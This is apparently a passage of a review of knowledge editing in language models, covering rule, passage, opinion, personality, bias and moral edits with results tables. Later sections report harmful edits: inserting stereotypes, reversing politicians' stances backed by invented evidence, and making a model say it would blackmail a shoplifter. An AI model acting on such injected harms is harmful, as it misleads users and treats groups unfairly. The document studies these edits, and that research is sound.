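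Two scores apply only to rules. Rule understanding measures whether the model gives the new rule consistently across its forms, and instance portability measures whether it applies the rule correctly to numbers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers. The table shows the results for GPT-J. The GRACE editor keeps the weights fixed and stores replacement hidden states for edited prompts.

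| GPT-J | Edit success | Paraphrase score | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80.2% | 44.3% | 17.3% | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 88.9% | 41.8% | 44.8% | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| GRACE | 94.5% | 1.2% | – | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Rule in the prompt | 67.0% | 51.2% | – | 30.9% | 18.9% |
| DMLE | 95.0% | 58.2% | 46.8% | 59.2% | 84.9% |

Models edited with MEMIT usually give the new answer to the edited prompt but rarely pass the test of rule understanding, while models edited with DMLE do well on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that an editing method has to match how a model organizes the different forms of a rule.

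However, the comparison is uneven. DMLE received all three forms of each rule, whereas the other methods received one form per edit, and Wang and colleagues averaged those methods' scores over the three forms. MEMIT may have done badly on rule understanding mainly because it received only one form at a time.

### What the split contributes

An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, can separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues first edited all three forms in the layers that MEMIT-style editors normally use, then moved the updates to the layers suggested by tracing. The first row of the table repeats the MEMIT baseline for comparison.

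| | Qwen2-7B: instances | Qwen2-7B: rule understanding | Llama 3 8B: instances | Llama 3 8B: rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form per edit | 39.9% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Three forms, usual layers, separate updates | 50.6% | 82.5% | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| Three forms, usual layers, one joint update | 51.4% | 84.3% | 37.3% | 43.0% |
| Three forms, split layers, separate updates | 63.9% | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
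| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT in rule understanding, and 63 of those points come from supplying all three forms. The proportion is similar on Llama 3. The high scores therefore show mostly that a model can learn the three statements an editor inserts. ChainEdit also raised its scores by inserting the conclusions along with the fact.

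The choice of layers matters more for instances. On Qwen2-7B, moving the separate updates to the split layers raised instance portability from 50.6% to 63.9%, though the gain on Llama 3 was only about five points.

This gain could have a simpler cause than the location of the knowledge. All three prompts contain the subject "geometric mean", so their keys are probably similar, and MEMIT's update is a compromise when several edits attach different values to similar keys. Putting the instances in other layers would remove that conflict wherever the model stores them. However, a joint update should also reduce the conflict, because it is optimized for all three forms together, and it left instance portability at 51.4%, which counts against this explanation. Swapping the layers, with instances in the early ones and formulas in the middle, would test it more directly.

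### Applying a rule to new numbers

How far the test questions differ from the edits also matters. In Wang and colleagues' geometric-mean example, the question for rule understanding begins "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as", the same prompt that the edit uses for the description. For DMLE, a correct answer is just another measure of edit success. It would be evidence that a rule had spread only if the editor had changed the formula alone.

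The edit contains the numbers 16 and 9, and the instance question asks for the geometric mean of 12 and 13. The edited GPT-J wrote √(12 + 13) = √25 = 5, so it put the new numbers into the new formula. But both pairs add up to 25, so the model may have taken the final answer from the edit. Testing with numbers such as 20 and 16, which should give 6, would rule this out.

The other published example changes the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray on either side of a boundary to the refractive indices of the two materials. The true law is $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$, and the edit replaces it with

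$$n_1 - \sin\theta_1 = n_2 - \sin\theta_2.$$

With $n_1 = 1.5$, $\sin\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $n_2 = 1.2$, the false law gives $\sin\theta_2 = 0.2$, while the true law gives 0.625. The edited model output 0.2, which is good evidence that it applied the false law, unless the example used in the edit happened to have the same answer. But when given a reworded prompt for the formula, the model produced an equation that matched neither law.

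GPT-J also had trouble applying the true rules. Before the edit, it gave the geometric mean of 3 and 4 as 3.5, their ordinary average. For 12 and 13, it multiplied the numbers but did not take the square root. An edited model may therefore fail an instance question because it is bad at arithmetic. Only comparing its accuracy with the unedited model's accuracy on the true rules could show how often this happens.

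After the geometric-mean edit, the model also began to write about the geometric mean when a prompt asked for the formula for the arithmetic mean. Locality was only 46.8% on GPT-J overall, so such errors are probably common.

These experiments don't show whether a model can work out instances from an edited formula alone. Testing that would require editing only the formula and then asking about new numbers. The baselines include such edits, but their scores average the results with those from editing descriptions and instances. MEMIT's 39.9% instance portability on Qwen2-7B suggests that editing a single form carries over to some extent, but it doesn't show which form is responsible.

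DMLE beat the prompt method on instances by 28 points on GPT-J and 14 on Qwen2-7B, but each prompt also contained only one of the formula, the description or a worked instance. A prompt with all three might do much better.

### Definitions and laws

Even a model that applied a new formula perfectly might not have changed a belief about the world. "Geometric mean" is a defined term, and an edit could just attach the name to another quantity. An edited model could still give 6, the true geometric mean of 4 and 9, as the side length of a square with the same area as a 4-by-9 rectangle. That answer wouldn't contradict the new formula, because the question doesn't use the redefined term.

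Under the false law of refraction, a ray that enters glass ($n = 1.5$) from air ($n = 1$) straight on would turn by 30 degrees, because $\sin\theta_2$ would have to be 0.5. A model that believed this law should predict the bend even when a user asks about a beam and a glass block without mentioning refraction or a formula. The published example questions are all much closer to the wording of the edit, so they test whether the model can retrieve and use a formula more than whether its beliefs about light have changed.

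### One legal rule and many cases

A single change to a legal rule can affect many cases. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, drivers with a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80% receive a six-month license suspension and a $1,000 fine. A model that has learned this rule should give the same penalty for a driver at 0.56%. An editor could instead insert each case separately, but making many edits damages the model, a problem Zhou and colleagues call over-editing. As they made more of these edits to Llama 2 7B with ROME, edit success fell from 93.3% to 6.4%.

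The paper's own method, Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE), leaves the model's weights unchanged. A second network compresses each new rule into a set of numbers and stores them. For each question, RTE combines the stored rules that seem relevant and feeds the result into every attention layer, as if extra text came before the question.

The table shows word-overlap F1 scores on the mixed set of rules from all three fields, first for the edited rules and then for their instances.

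| Llama 2 7B | 3 edits: rules | 3 edits: instances | 100 edits: rules | 100 edits: instances | All edits: rules | All edits: instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85.9 | 95.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GRACE | 93.3 | 3.9 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 85.8 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 83.0 | 68.7 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

ROME scored surprisingly well after three edits, and its later collapse came more from the damage done by repeated edits than from any difficulty with rules. But three edits are a small sample, and ROME did much worse on legal rules alone, scoring 12.9 on the rules and 5.9 on their instances.

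Some of the instance scores may also come from overfitting. The right answer for the driver at 0.56% matches the answer in the rule word for word, so a model that repeated this penalty for every question about drunk driving would pass. A question about a driver at 0.10% would reveal the mistake, but none of the benchmark's three measures (edit success, paraphrase score and portability) tests cases outside a rule's range.

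RTE's results on instances have another explanation. The method is trained on the right answers about instances as well as rules. The test uses new rules, so the method has learned something general about how rules apply, much as REMEDI learned which features go together. But the added network has learned this, and the edited model may not be working out the cases itself.

### Why a passage does not fit the usual edit

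A passage has no single object for an editor to replace. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, identify two difficulties with the usual key, which is taken at the subject. First, a question about a passage may have no clear subject. When they attached ROME's edits to the last token of the question instead of the subject, success on ordinary facts fell from 77.9% to 44.1%. Second, the key contains nothing about the words that come after the subject.

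Long answers cause further problems. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a change to one hidden state loses influence as the model writes more text. MEMIT and AlphaEdit became much less effective when the target was longer than 30 tokens. Code and mathematical derivations were difficult regardless of length, because the unedited model gave the target text a very low probability and a single change could not raise it enough.

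Small errors also add up over a long text. If a model gave each correct token in a 200-token passage a 99% probability when all the earlier tokens were right, it would write the whole passage exactly about 13% of the time.

### How UnKE and AnyEdit change the write

Deng and colleagues' method, UnKE, gives up both the subject key and the restriction to a single matrix. It works in two steps:

1. It searches for a hidden state at the last token of the question, after the seventh layer, from which the remaining layers will produce the whole passage.
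2. It trains all the weights of that layer, including attention, until the layer produces this hidden state in response to the question.

In the second step, UnKE also penalizes changes to the hidden states of ordinary text and of the earlier tokens in the question. Without the penalty for the earlier tokens, the similarity in meaning between the model's answers and the target passages fell from 99.6 to 21.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

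Deng and colleagues justify UnKE's broader edit by noting that MEMIT works about equally well at many layers, which they take to mean that knowledge is distributed. But as with Hase and colleagues' results, successful edits don't show where the knowledge is stored. A better argument for UnKE is that training both the MLP and the attention in the chosen layer worked better than training either alone.

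UnKE's broader edits are somewhat less local than ROME's. On a benchmark of ordinary facts, accuracy on other facts about the edited subject was 90.4% with UnKE and 96.8% with ROME. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. But the unedited model scored only 29.8%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so damage from editing could not have lowered the score much.

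AnyEdit keeps MEMIT's kind of update but divides the passage $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$. The probability of the whole passage after a question $X$ is the product of the probabilities of its chunks:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

The editor can therefore work on one chunk at a time. It gives the model the question and the chunks so far, then changes the hidden state of the last token so that the next chunk becomes likely. Each edit has a short target, however long the passage is. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version, AnyEdit\*, that trains a whole layer, as UnKE does.

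The next table shows how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the target passages, using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap in the same order on a scale of 0 to 100. UnKEBench is Deng and colleagues' own set of 1,000 false passages. The figures for AKEW, another benchmark, are for its passages based on CounterFact.

| Qwen2.5-7B | UnKEBench: original question | UnKEBench: reworded | AKEW: original question | AKEW: reworded |
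|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 25.9 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 42.8 | 38.3 | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| UnKE | 91.0 | 67.0 | 90.4 | 29.3 |
| AnyEdit | 94.9 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 43.5 |
| AnyEdit\* | 98.8 | 82.6 | 99.0 | 33.0 |

Both new methods make a model reproduce passages that MEMIT and AlphaEdit cannot insert. But whether the model reproduces them depends heavily on how the question is worded, especially on AKEW, where AnyEdit\*'s score falls from 99.0 to 33.0 when the question is reworded. *μKE* (2025), which describes a related method, reports that both that method and AnyEdit did worse than UnKE on reworded questions in one test on UnKEBench. It suggests that optimizing so strongly for exact recall makes an edit less general.

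Ordinary finetuning may work better than these comparisons suggest. It failed badly in the early tests on passages, but Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, treat this failure as abnormal and identify four factors that could affect its performance. Their improved version outperformed the best editors, and its average lead grew from 6.8% to 10.8% as more passages were inserted together. If finetuning can do this, the earlier results are weak evidence that passages need a special method.

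### Reciting a passage and using it

A model that has learned a passage should be able to answer questions about it. UnKEBench tests this with short sub-questions. One of its passages presents George Rankin as a state representative who campaigns for environmental protection. The main question is what his occupation is, and a sub-question might be which office he holds.

Deng and colleagues compared the edited models with a model that had the passage in its prompt. The first two columns show BLEU scores, another measure of word overlap with the passage, and the last shows accuracy on the sub-questions.

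| Llama 2 7B Chat | Original question | Reworded question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.7 | 33.4 | 24.4% |
| MEMIT | 35.8 | 33.2 | 26.4% |
| LoRA finetuning | 74.8 | 67.8 | 34.5% |
| UnKE | 98.6 | 76.9 | 42.5% |
| Passage in the prompt | 34.2 | 31.6 | 94.6% |

UnKE makes the model reproduce the passage almost word for word, but the model answers fewer than half of the sub-questions correctly. With the passage in its prompt, the same model reproduces much less of the wording but answers nearly all the sub-questions correctly. Word overlap is therefore a poor measure of whether an edited model can use what it has learned.

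Deng and colleagues compare putting the passage in the prompt to "cheating", because it does not change the model's internal knowledge. That is a fair reason not to count it as an edit, but the result still shows that this model can answer the sub-questions when it has the text. The failure after UnKE edits must therefore come from how the edit makes the passage available. Even the 42.5% may overstate the edit's effect, since an unedited model could answer some sub-questions from general knowledge or by guessing.

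The cause may be that UnKE attaches the passage to the last token of one question, and a sub-question about Rankin's office ends differently and produces a different hidden state. AnyEdit might have even more trouble with details in the middle of a passage, because it ties each later chunk to the text just before it, and a sub-question doesn't contain that text. Jiang and colleagues' main results measure similarity to the passage, so they don't show whether AnyEdit has this problem. For code, similarity is also a poor measure of whether the program would run.

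*MULFE*, a benchmark for edits in free text, likewise separates literal memory from deeper understanding and reasoning. In its tests, edited models behave inconsistently across these levels, and the higher levels remain difficult. The paper also proposes SIDE, a method that uses in-context distillation, which generally means training a model to give the same answers without a text that it would give with the text in its prompt. This addresses the gap in the table because the model is trained on the answers that the passage supports rather than on the passage itself.

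Other benchmarks use texts as a source of facts rather than as passages to reproduce. According to Deng and colleagues, EvEdit, which concerns edits about events, builds multi-sentence texts from generated and repeated triples. DocTER (2025), an evaluation of edits based on documents, first appeared in 2023 as Eva-KELLM, whose documents repeatedly expand on particular triples. AKEW uses texts to change what a model knows about an entity. This aim is closer to changing a belief, because someone can learn from a document without memorizing its wording. It also requires a different score, because a model that repeats 99% of an AKEW passage has not necessarily learned the fact the passage was meant to teach.

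Letting the model recite the passage first might narrow the gap. If a user asked the original question and then a sub-question, the passage would already be in the conversation, and the model could answer from it much as it does from a prompt. Written reasoning helps with multi-hop questions in the same way. But someone would still have to ask the original question in roughly the right words, whereas a belief should be available whenever it is relevant.

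## Opinions and personality

Researchers have tried to edit three different things that they call opinions. The first is the recorded stance of a public figure, such as Donald Trump's opposition to higher taxes on the wealthy. The second is the opinion a model gives as its own when a user asks whether such taxes are a good idea. The third is a lasting trait, such as a political leaning or a gloomy personality, that shows in many opinions.

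Unlike a public figure's stance, which has a natural subject (the person's name) and a right answer, the model's own opinion about taxes has no natural subject and no right answer in the public record. An edit attached to "higher taxes on the wealthy" would probably also change the model's answers about what Trump thinks of them, while an edit attached to "I" could change every other opinion the model voices. A personality trait is even harder to express as a subject-relation-object triple, because it doesn't have a particular topic.

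### Reversing a public figure's stance

Cao and colleagues took their data from OnTheIssues, a website that documents the positions of US public figures. They kept 2,178 stances that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B could already reproduce correctly, covering 261 people and 19 kinds of issue. Each edit reverses one stance, for example from "opposes" to "supports".

Unedited models usually back up such answers with a speech, a vote or a news report. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 score each answer on whether the evidence fits the new stance:

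- **0:** the answer does not clearly state the new stance.
- **1:** it states the new stance, but gives no evidence, unsourced evidence or evidence against it.
- **2:** it states the new stance and supports it with sourced evidence.

GPT-4.1 had instructions to ignore whether the evidence was true. Members of the research team scored 200 of the edits by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1 on over 95% of them.

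They tested eight editors, making one edit at a time: ROME, four kinds of finetuning (FT-M, LoRA, AdaLoRA and DPO), and three methods that add a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text (ActAdd, CAA and BiPO). The table shows some of the results for Llama. In the last two columns, a high score means the model still gives its original stances on matters the edit should not affect.

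| Llama 3.1 8B | New stance (0–2) | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, analysis first | Same person, other issue (0–2) | Same issue, other person (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.04 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 7.4% | 13.1% | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7% | 9.1% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
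| ROME, prompt asks for evidence | 1.91 | 84.8% | 77.0% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ROME, evidence in the edit | 1.64 | 81.0% | 73.1% | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| FT-M, evidence in the edit | 1.90 | 85.9% | 70.8% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The vector methods mostly failed to change the stance. ROME and most kinds of finetuning scored about 1, which Cao and colleagues describe as a superficial change. After one ROME edit, Llama said that Kamala Harris supports an "absolute right to gun ownership" and added nothing more. Mistral said the same, but then called the claim misleading and described a bill to ban assault weapons that she had supposedly co-authored.

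Llama's answer may lack evidence because the target of the edit was a single bare sentence, and the model learned to stop after it. Mistral's answer is a better sign that the old belief survived. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests how this could happen. In its experiments on ordinary facts, applying a single small mask to the edited model reversed over 70% of the edits that had not been used to make the mask. It concludes that locate-then-edit methods suppress retrieval of the old knowledge without removing it.

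The edits also badly damaged the same person's other stances. After ROME edits, the score for these stances fell from 1.73 to 0.08, so at least 92% of answers no longer gave the original stance at all. Other people's stances on the same issue were damaged less. This looks like subject overfitting, with the politician's name as the subject.

### Making the evidence agree

When Cao and colleagues prompted the model to add supporting evidence after its answer, ROME's score rose to 1.91. For example, the edited Llama cited a 2019 Guardian article in which Trump supposedly defended abortion as a matter of personal freedom.

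Someone who wanted to spread a false stance couldn't control other people's prompts, so the researchers moved the evidence into the edit. They first edited the stance alone and asked the edited model for evidence, then edited again with both the stance and this evidence as the target. Without any special prompt, the score reached 1.64 with ROME and 1.90 with FT-M on Llama, and 1.76 and 1.90 on Mistral. Other stances were also better preserved than after the plain edits, though those of the same person were still mostly lost.

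This work adds a useful test to the four standard scores by checking whether an opinion agrees with the reasons the model gives for it. A model that has only learned to repeat a sentence will often fail, but a model can also pass by making things up. One edited model supported Harris's new opposition to higher taxes with statements from her "2016 presidential campaign", although she ran for the Senate that year. The reasons should also fit the model's other answers about the person. If an edit makes Harris a supporter of gun rights, a tester could ask which gun laws she has sponsored, without mentioning her stance, and check whether the list fits that view.

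Edits also work less well when the model has to give reasons before its opinion. Once a model has written that Trump supports a policy, it can produce evidence for that claim just by continuing the text consistently, which is easier than reaching the new stance from the evidence. When the model had to analyse the evidence before choosing an answer, ROME's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 33.0%, and LoRA's from 60.6% to 1.0%. Some of this drop comes from stricter scoring, which also required the analysis to support the new stance. ROME reached 73.1% when the edit included evidence, but the model may have been repeating that evidence, much as ChainEdit's models may repeat inserted conclusions. The edited models also tended to drop the new stances when a user challenged them.

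### Opinions the model gives as its own

Opinions can't be checked against a public record, so agreement between an opinion and its reasons matters even more than it does for facts. Early work did not test this agreement. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), which introduced SERAC, included a task called ConvSent that measured only whether a small chatbot sounded positive or negative about a topic such as vaccines.

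Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, came closer to editing evaluative beliefs. They used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as a particular expert would. Nine experts had scored proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The edits raised exact matches from 17.9% to 27.9% and cut errors of two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%. AlphaEdit beat LoRA finetuning for five of the nine experts, but never by more than five percentage points. LoRA beat AlphaEdit by 26 percentage points for one of the other experts.

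Some judgments were much easier to edit than others. At best, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 44.5% for technical validity, but only from 1.2% to 6.6% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues argue that judgments are harder to edit when they depend on values or on knowledge from outside the proposal. That explanation doesn't fit every result, because accuracy on market size also doubled, and judging a market seems to require outside knowledge.

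They also added each expert's stated criteria to the edits, which had described only the expert's background. This lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points, and adding the experts' reasoning about examples did not help. One explanation is that experts can't fully put their standards into words. Another is that they answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some of their reasons may be rationalizations. When experts scored proposals again three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. If people's opinions and reasons match this loosely, it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement from a model.

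Changing a model's opinion on one political topic often changes its opinions on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, finetuned four models on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one topic at a time, such as race or the economy. About 4% of the units in the feed-forward layers differed in activity between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions on all six topics. Copying the activity of these units from a right-leaning version into the original Llama 3.1 8B moved its answers to the right across topics. Copying the activity of units specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic. Freezing the units shared across topics during finetuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average.

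The researchers treat this spread as a side effect, but some of it could also reflect a coherent view. Someone who comes to distrust government spending, for example, may have reasons to change their mind about several policies. To distinguish a coherent view from a side effect, a tester would have to ask for the model's reasons on each topic and check whether they support the new answers.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found that partisan identity corresponds to a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening or removing the component along that direction while the model writes changes its output systematically. If a political leaning works like this, rewriting what one layer adds for one subject is unlikely to change it.

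### Personality traits

In *Editing Personality for Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited personality traits through the opinions a model expresses. They chose 2,000 topics and had GPT-4 write opinions on each that expressed extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. For the French town of Arras, the extraverted opinion is a recommendation to visit, while the neurotic one is that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. Each edit specifies a topic and a trait, and they tested it by asking the model what it thinks of the topic.

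They compared two trained editors, SERAC and MEND (a network that computes changes to the weights), with two methods that only change the prompt. One, IKE, gives the model examples to imitate. The table shows two kinds of score for Llama 2 7B Chat. The edit score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the prewritten opinions. For trait accuracy, a classifier identifies the trait in text the model writes itself.

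| Llama 2 7B Chat | Edit score | Trait accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.7 | no fluent text |
| MEND | 48.6 | 29.8% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 72.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.3 | 68.5% |

The methods rank in nearly opposite order on the two scores, so probabilities for prewritten sentences are a poor guide to what an edited model will write. MEND often produced incoherent text, and even after Mao and colleagues removed those cases, its accuracy was below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three traits.

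The benchmark also does not quite test a change of personality. A lasting trait should show in opinions on topics the edit never mentioned, but the benchmark counts changes to those opinions as errors. An ideal edit would therefore make the model gloomy only about Arras.

In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this broader change by editing statements whose subject is "I". They applied a version of ROME to 12 statements per trait, based on the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. One edit changes the continuation of "I usually feel more persuaded by" from "emotionally" to "factual". GPT-4o then judged how often the model's replies in everyday conversations expressed the trait.

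On Qwen2.5 1.5B, edits for the "thinking" type raised this rate from 36.5% to 62.0%, while a prompt asking for the same trait lowered it to 30.5%. On Mistral 7B, the edits raised the rate only from 38.1% to 44.4%, and prompts worked better than edits on all eight traits. Most of the change seems to be in tone. When a user mentioned relaxing after a good day at work, the unedited Qwen replied "You're doing great!" and the edited one replied "You have an interesting perspective." Such replies give little evidence that the edited model would reason differently.

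*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a harder version of the task, in which the prompt asked for one trait and the edit aimed for another. Every method's success varied widely across the six combinations.

### Social bias

Stereotypes are general beliefs about groups, and removing one requires more than replacing the object of a single fact. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of sentences in which a model preferred the more stereotyped one, and edited the model to prefer the other. For example, Llama 2 7B rated "Arab people are rich" as more probable than "Arab people are poor". The method would correct this by making the second sentence more probable, although it is also a false generalization.

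ROME succeeded on 95.8% of the sentences and MEMIT on 94.2%. But when the researchers reworded both the preferred and the stereotyped sentences, success fell to 5.0% and 3.1%. This test is strict, since every rewording of the preferred sentence had to be more probable than every rewording of the stereotyped one. Still, the edits seem to have raised the probability of particular wordings more than they changed a view about a group.

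A series of edits appeared to reduce bias more broadly. With ROME, the share of stereotyped choices on a separate test fell from 66.9% to 47.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. However, a model that chose at random would also score 50%. The same model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69.1% to 50.1%, which is about what guessing would score. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from damage to the model.

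Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, set a more sensible target by training networks to change the weights so that a model gives equal probability to "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". On Llama 3 8B, the preference for gender stereotypes fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, but the preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones also fell by 13 points. Equal probabilities don't amount to an unbiased belief, because a model that rejected such generalizations would give both sentences a low probability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse.

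Later work tries to change something more general than a sentence. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used three yes-or-no questions about race and problem-solving to find units linked to knowledge about bias. Strengthening these units also reduced racial stereotypes that the questions had not mentioned.

Biased edits can also affect answers on other topics. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted single stereotyped sentences into Llama 3 8B, such as one saying that the poor performer in math is female. After they used ROME to insert gender stereotypes, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation, while its scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. One sentence may have made the model more prejudiced in general, or it may only have made the model less willing to say that it lacks the information.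 The second explanation is possible because the edit replaces the answer "unknown" with the name of a group, and the bias test counts any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalent as biased. Asking the model to explain its answers would help to distinguish the two, since a prejudiced model should give prejudiced reasons.

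## Moral judgments

Researchers have tried two kinds of moral edit. One changes a model's description of an act, such as confessing to a mistake. The other changes its answer about what it would do in a particular situation. Both insert a short answer to a single prompt, whereas a moral belief should affect a wide range of judgments and decisions.

### CounterMoral

Ripa and Davies published the CounterMoral benchmark in March 2026 but ran the experiments in 2024, mainly on GPT-2 XL. The benchmark's edits fall under four ethical theories. In one edit, confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

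| Theory | Basis of moral judgment | Action | Old judgment | New judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | rules | cheating on an exam | dishonesty | creativity |
| Care ethics | caring relationships | creating a list of special dates | thoughtfulness | redundancy |
| Virtue ethics | character | paying for an item someone left behind | generosity | interference |
| Utilitarianism | consequences for well-being | funding wildlife conservation | protects biodiversity | protects tourism |

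GPT-4 wrote most of the dataset. For each theory, it listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and ten specific versions of each, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. This gave 300 specific actions per theory. Each edit comes with ten rewordings of the action and ten of the verb. For example, one rewording of "Stealing from a store is seen as" changes the action to "Shoplifting from a retail outlet", and another changes the verb to "is regarded as".

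The table shows average scores on the specific actions for all four theories together, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| GPT-2 XL | Edit success | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME's scores differ so much because its key comes from the last token of the action phrase. Rewording the verb leaves that phrase intact, so the model still retrieves the new judgment. "Shoplifting from a retail outlet" ends in a different word, so it produces a different key. Ripa and Davies give essentially the same explanation.

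MEMIT, which also takes its key from the subject, had the same problem. When the researchers inserted all 300 edits for a theory at once, MEMIT averaged 0.93 for edit success, 0.80 for reworded verbs and 0.26 for reworded actions. A larger model helped somewhat. On the broad actions, ROME scored 0.30 for reworded actions on GPT-2 XL and 0.47 on Llama 2 7B.

### What the CounterMoral scores measure

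Ripa and Davies conclude that editing can effectively change a model's "moral outlook". Their results support the weaker claim that editing can change which word a model uses to describe an act.

Many of the edits don't reverse a moral verdict. Funding wildlife conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism, and cheating on an exam can be both dishonest and creative. Other edits come closer, such as one from GPT-4's instructions that changes telling the truth from "virtuous" to "naive". But that sentence begins "Telling the truth is considered", which could report what most people think, so a model could complete it either way without taking a position.

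The four theories also matter less than they appear to, because the benchmark tests rewordings of the edited sentence and has no questions about new cases, reasons or choices. Deontologists and utilitarians disagree about cases such as lying to prevent a serious harm, but the edited model never has to decide one. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that moral judgments often depend on context in ways that simple paraphrases don't capture.

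It is also unclear whether GPT-2 XL held the original judgments. Before editing, the model gave the old judgment a clearly higher probability than the new one for utilitarianism and a slightly higher one for deontology, but the average difference was close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. Many edits in those last two groups may have added a judgment where the model had no firm preference, rather than overturning a belief.

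Editing hardly changed the probabilities on prompts about other acts, so the locality results look excellent. However, the researchers had to replace their original measure because it gave every method the same score, and they still describe their locality prompts and scoring as limited.

Because LoRA did better than ROME, Ripa and Davies suggest that a model's moral reasoning may be "more distributed across its parameters" than its factual knowledge. They didn't test this. They skipped causal tracing, used the EasyEdit toolkit's default layer, and didn't compare the methods on ordinary facts under the same conditions. A simpler explanation is that ROME's edit relies on a key that depends on how the action is worded. LoRA beat ROME by 0.59 on reworded actions but only by 0.14 on reworded verbs, where the action phrase stays the same. If the main problem were that moral knowledge is distributed,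 there would be no obvious reason for ROME to do so much better with the action phrase unchanged.

### Editing what a model says it would do

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used editing to steer the ethical behavior of agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to dilemmas on which people disagree. In 201 of the scenarios, the edit changes what the model would do, and the situation takes the place of the subject in a factual edit. In the other 800, the edit changes the model's judgment of an act.

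Huang and colleagues illustrate such an edit with a question about how the model would behave as a security guard who witnesses shoplifting. The original model's answer is to apprehend the shoplifter and contact the authorities, while the edited model's answer is to blackmail the shoplifter. Edits can also make answers less harmful. In another example, the answer changes from throwing a grenade at a sniper near civilians to stopping the sniper without endangering them.

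The researchers tested ROME, FT-M (a form of finetuning), and in-context editing, which puts the new behavior in the prompt. ROME and FT-M were highly effective on the edited scenarios across several open-weight models, whether the target behavior was good or harmful. MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE gave broadly similar results.

Only in-context editing was possible for 20 proprietary models, because outsiders can't change their weights. It worked much better for good behavior than for harmful behavior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3 resisted harmful edits better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. All of these models are now old, and the results provide little evidence about belief in any case, because rejecting a harmful instruction shows only that a model declined to follow it.

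High success on the edited scenario shows only that the edit changed the model's response to that scenario. The tests also measure only what a model says it would do, such as when dealing with a shoplifter, and not what it actually does.

Huang and colleagues report that a single edit could shift "moral accuracy", the share of answers that match the datasets' labels, across many other scenarios. In their results, ROME and FT-M generally shifted it more than in-context editing did.

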